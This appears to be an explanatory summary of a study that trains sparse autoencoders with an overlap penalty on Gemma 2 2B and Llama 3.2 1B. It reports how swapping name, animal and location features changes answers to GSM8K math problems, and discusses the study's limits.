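Here μ is the average squared overlap between features, σ² is the variance of an active feature's strength, and δ is the size of the intervention. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix from features to output scores can stretch a vector. The proof assumes that the model reads each feature along its own direction without a threshold, so the result includes cross-talk that a nonlinear layer could remove.

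By the Welch bound, (m − 1)μ is at least m/d − 1, which is about 27 for the m = 65,536 entries and d = 2,304 dimensions in the main experiment. Reducing overlap lowers the upper bound on the error, but the actual error may not fall.

The experiment had two stages:

1. Take an existing TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with k = 20, and continue training it on mathematical questions with an added penalty on the squared overlaps between dictionary entries. To save computation, each step penalises the overlaps among only 1,024 randomly chosen entries.
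2. Freeze the dictionary, insert the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and train the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder to predict the next token.

All information has to pass through the SAE, and no error node restores what the dictionary leaves out, so the model has to learn to work without it.

Accuracy on GSM8K math problems was slightly below the 66.5% to 77.7% reported for 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, and it didn't differ significantly between penalty strengths. Because the baseline was an SAE trained without the penalty, the comparison shows that the penalty reduced accuracy very little, but it doesn't test how inserting an SAE affects accuracy.

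Miller and colleagues then swapped features. Using 30 GSM8K problems and 12 features for male first names, they tried all 3,960 combinations. Whenever the feature for the original name was active, they set it to zero and switched on another name's feature at a strength of 200. They also ran smaller tests with animals and locations.

| Measure (no penalty → strongest penalty) | First names | Animals | Locations |
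| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New word appears in the answer | 62.2% → 74.9% | 90.6% → 93.4% | 60.0% → 56.4% |
| Original wording preserved | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.898 → 0.894 |
| Change in the features used | 0.222 → 0.214 | 0.259 → 0.246 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

The second measure is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order. The third compares how often the model used each feature before and after the swap, and lower values mean less disturbance. The old word almost never remained at this strength, with or without the penalty.

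The clearest gain was that the new first name appeared more often. Other effects on first names were small, and weaker penalties preserved less of the original wording than no penalty did. For animals, the share of correct final answers also rose, from 62.8% to 72.5%.

For locations, the strongest penalty reduced the disturbance to other features, but didn't make the new location appear more often or preserve more of the wording. The difference between 60.0% and 56.4% is only five of 140 swaps. Miller and colleagues point out that a correct solution often doesn't need to mention the location. The main text reports a significant gain in wording for locations, but the paper's tables show that gain for animals.

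The penalty didn't make features easier to insert at every insertion strength. At a strength of 10, the new location appeared in 42.1% of answers without the penalty and 22.9% with the strongest penalty. The corresponding figures for animals were 65.3% and 48.7%.

A second experiment with Llama 3.2 1B supported the first-name result. New names appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties removed old names more reliably.

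In one example, replacing "Mike" with a feature for aquariums made the Gemma model write about Aquaman and still reach the correct answer, 624. But changing a name, an animal or a location shouldn't affect the arithmetic in these problems, so the swaps don't test whether someone could change one step of the model's reasoning without disturbing the others.

They also don't show how the original Gemma stores its features, because training changed the model to suit the dictionary. That training used only mathematical questions. With the strongest penalty, the SAE used about two thirds as many entries as it did without the penalty, so some of the reduction in overlap may come from representing fewer features. The features kept their labels, and descriptions of them were about as accurate at every penalty strength. But to learn why the original model refused a scrambled request, a researcher would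 still have to study that model, including the parts of its activations that the dictionary leaves out.
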